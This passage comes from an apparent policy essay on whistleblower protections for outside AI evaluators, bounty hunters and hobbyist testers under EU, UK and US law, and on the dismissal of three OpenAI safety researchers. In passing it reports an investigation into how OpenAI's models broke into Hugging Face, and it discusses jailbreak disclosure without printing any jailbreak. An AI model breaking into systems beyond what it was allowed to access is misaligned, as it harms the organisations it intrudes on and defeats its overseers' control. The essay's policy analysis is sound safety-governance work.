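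2. **External report.** The person can go to a public authority after an internal report or instead of one. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report. It must normally give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay.
3. **Public disclosure.** The law protects a person who goes public if they have already reported externally and no appropriate action has followed within the time allowed.

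A person can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if an external report would put them at risk of retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

Under the ordinary route, a tester whose developer doesn't respond must also have given an authority a chance to act before going public. Suppose a freelancer reports a breach to a developer on 1 September 2026 and has heard nothing by 8 December, when the developer's time runs out. If the freelancer goes to an authority the next day, they may have to wait until 9 March 2027 to go public, or until 9 June if the authority justifies taking six months. If they had gone straight to the authority on 1 September, they could have gone public from about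 1 December, close to Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

An outside tester is often better off reporting to the authority first, because the Directive requires a company to open its internal channel to its own workers but lets it decide whether to admit freelancers and contractors' staff. The tester can still email the developer the same day so that it can start fixing the problem.

The report must concern an actual or likely breach, but the tester needs only a reasonable suspicion of one. A jailbreak isn't by itself a breach of the AI Act, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. However, the developer's failure to assess or reduce the systemic risk that a jailbreak reveals may be a breach. The tester should therefore describe both the flaw and what the developer did about it.

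The Directive forbids forms of retaliation that outside testers could face, including cancelling a contract for services and blacklisting someone across an industry. If a person shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the company must prove that it acted for another reason. A person who reports properly isn't liable for violating an NDA or revealing a trade secret, provided they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported. A contract can't waive these rights.

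The word "necessary" limits what a tester can publish. Naming the model and describing the developer's inaction may be necessary to reveal a breach of the AI Act, but publishing a prompt that gets the model to answer weapons questions almost never is.

### Who has a work-related context

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context". This means any kind of work activity through which they get the information and in which they could face retaliation for reporting it. The breach can be at another organisation they are in contact with through work.

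An evaluator's employee fits this definition well. A METR researcher who tests OpenAI's model learns about OpenAI through their work, and OpenAI could retaliate by ending the assessment. The Directive explicitly covers people who work under the supervision of contractors and suppliers. It also gives some protection to organisations connected with the person who reports, so METR might have a claim if it lost the contract.

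The Directive also covers a freelancer whom the developer hires, because it includes self-employed people. A professional bounty hunter has a reasonable argument for the same treatment, since they do this work for a living and the developer can exclude them from future programmes. Someone who enters one bounty out of curiosity has a weaker case.

The Directive probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who tests a chatbot at home. According to its preamble, it protects people who depend economically on the organisation they report, and ordinary complainants and bystanders don't need this protection. A developer can close a hobbyist's account, but that is unlikely to count as retaliation at work. A university researcher's position is less clear, because testing is part of their job but they depend on the university for their salary and on the developer only for access.

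Barton-Cooper's legal protection would depend partly on whether he tested xAI's model as part of his job at MATS or in his own time. This seems odd, because the jailbreak would be equally dangerous either way.

Where the evaluator and developer are based may matter even more, because the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An American evaluator that loses a contract with an American developer may struggle to bring a claim in Europe. Its staff could report a breach to the AI Office and still have no practical remedy at home.

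In November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. It accepts anonymous reports and lets people exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Reports to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. But the Directive's reply deadlines are set for national authorities, so a tester who may later want to go public would be safer also reporting to one of them.

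### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers "workers", which includes employees, agency staff and some contractors who do the work personally. It generally excludes people who run their own businesses, and it doesn't cover hobbyists. An evaluator's employees are covered, but their claims are against the evaluator. If a developer persuaded an evaluator to dismiss a researcher who had raised a concern, the researcher could sue the evaluator but would have no claim against the developer under the Act.

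The Act is more helpful on what workers may report. Danger to anyone's health or safety, in the UK or abroad, qualifies even if no law has been broken, as long as the worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest. The worker can report it to their employer, a lawyer, or the organisation mainly responsible for the danger, which for an evaluator's employee would be the developer. They can also report it to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons". A tester should check whether the AI Security Institute is on that list before reporting to it.

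Like the EU Directive, the Act can protect wider disclosure, including to the press, but it sets no timetable. The worker must usually have raised substantially the same matter with the employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances and not for personal gain. A tribunal considers how serious the danger is and whether the disclosure breaches the employer's duty of confidentiality to someone else. This last factor could count against an evaluator's employee, because the evaluator will usually have promised the developer confidentiality.

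There is no cap on the compensation a worker can receive if they win. The Act also voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer that would prevent a protected disclosure, but this doesn't extend to the NDA between the evaluator and the developer.

| Law | Evaluator's employee | Freelancer hired by the developer | Hobbyist | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Only if a court treats them as an employee | No | No |
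| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Against the evaluator, but not the developer | Yes | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for reports about securities violations | Yes, for reports about securities violations | Yes, for reports about securities violations | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, on conditions |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Against the evaluator, but not the developer | Depends on the working arrangement | No | Yes, on conditions |

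### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the developer who are willing to talk to them. News emerged at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. In a less specific public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

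Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

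In a letter dated 29 October, 20 House Democrats point to a different organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. It reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

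Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She said she had asked for that access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

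OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitments (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it thinks the researchers shared, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. Disappearing messages could suggest concealment, but many people use them for privacy. A developer is entitled to protect its secrets, and it could have a sound case against an employee who was also raising safety concerns.

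SB 53 wouldn't protect an OpenAI employee who warned METR about a catastrophic risk without permission, because an outside evaluator isn't one of the permitted recipients. The federal bill has the same gap. To be protected, the employee would have to take the warning to a manager or an official, although METR might understand it better than either.

Developers could solve much of this problem by telling employees in writing which evaluators they may speak to and about what. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on this. A company may also, under the EU Directive, have an outside party run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator to do this, an employee who warned the evaluator about a breach would be making a protected internal report.

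### Extending protection, and what it might cost

Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or related safety information, under a written agreement. They would use "person" instead of "individual" so that an evaluation organisation could qualify as well as its staff. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract gives it influence over the person's work. A developer could then be liable for pressing METR to remove a researcher from a project.

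US law already protects employees of government contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, even though the government doesn't employ them. The same reasoning applies well to evaluators, because the developer brings them in to find problems and can punish them without being their employer.

The proposal would protect contracted and embedded evaluators, and perhaps bounty participants who test unreleased safeguards. It wouldn't protect a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account, because the system being tested is already public.

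Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure, which they acknowledge has no precedent in US whistleblower law. A person could go public if an earlier report had not led to adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting through the normal channels would be futile. Unlike the EU Directive, this version would allow someone to publish after reporting only to the developer and being ignored. That would help a tester whose developer is unresponsive, but "reasonable period" is vague. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would give both sides more certainty.

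The main objection to covering outside testers is that developers would respond by giving them less access. A company that can choose whether to admit an evaluator may hesitate if the evaluator's whole staff has a legal right to go to the government or the press. It could limit the evaluator to a short test of a finished model, which would leave the staff with less to report. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about contracts that require evaluators to escalate findings to the government.

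Comparisons with finance don't fully answer this objection, because listed companies must have an auditor, while most AI evaluations are voluntary. The three former OpenAI researchers feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI still included METR in the pilots it announced in November, although the access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised. This suggests a developer under public pressure may keep working with evaluators after a dispute over confidentiality, but one case isn't enough to predict how developers would react to a new law.

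Legislators could reduce the risk by first protecting confidential reports to a named authority. Developers have less to fear from these than from publication, and several have already promised the government that they will use outside evaluators. A law would also apply to every developer and evaluator, so a developer couldn't avoid it by choosing an evaluator willing to sign a stricter NDA. Protection for public disclosure could come later, or start with audits that the law requires, such as the annual ones in Illinois, because a developer can't refuse to admit those auditors.

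The objection hardly applies to independent researchers, because they use products that developers already sell to everyone. They don't need reinstatement or back pay. They would benefit more from a rule like the SEC's. It would forbid developers to use a contract, a lawsuit or an account ban to stop any individual from telling a public authority about a severe danger. The rule would also cover bounty participants, whose NDAs give them no clear permission to report such dangers to an authority.
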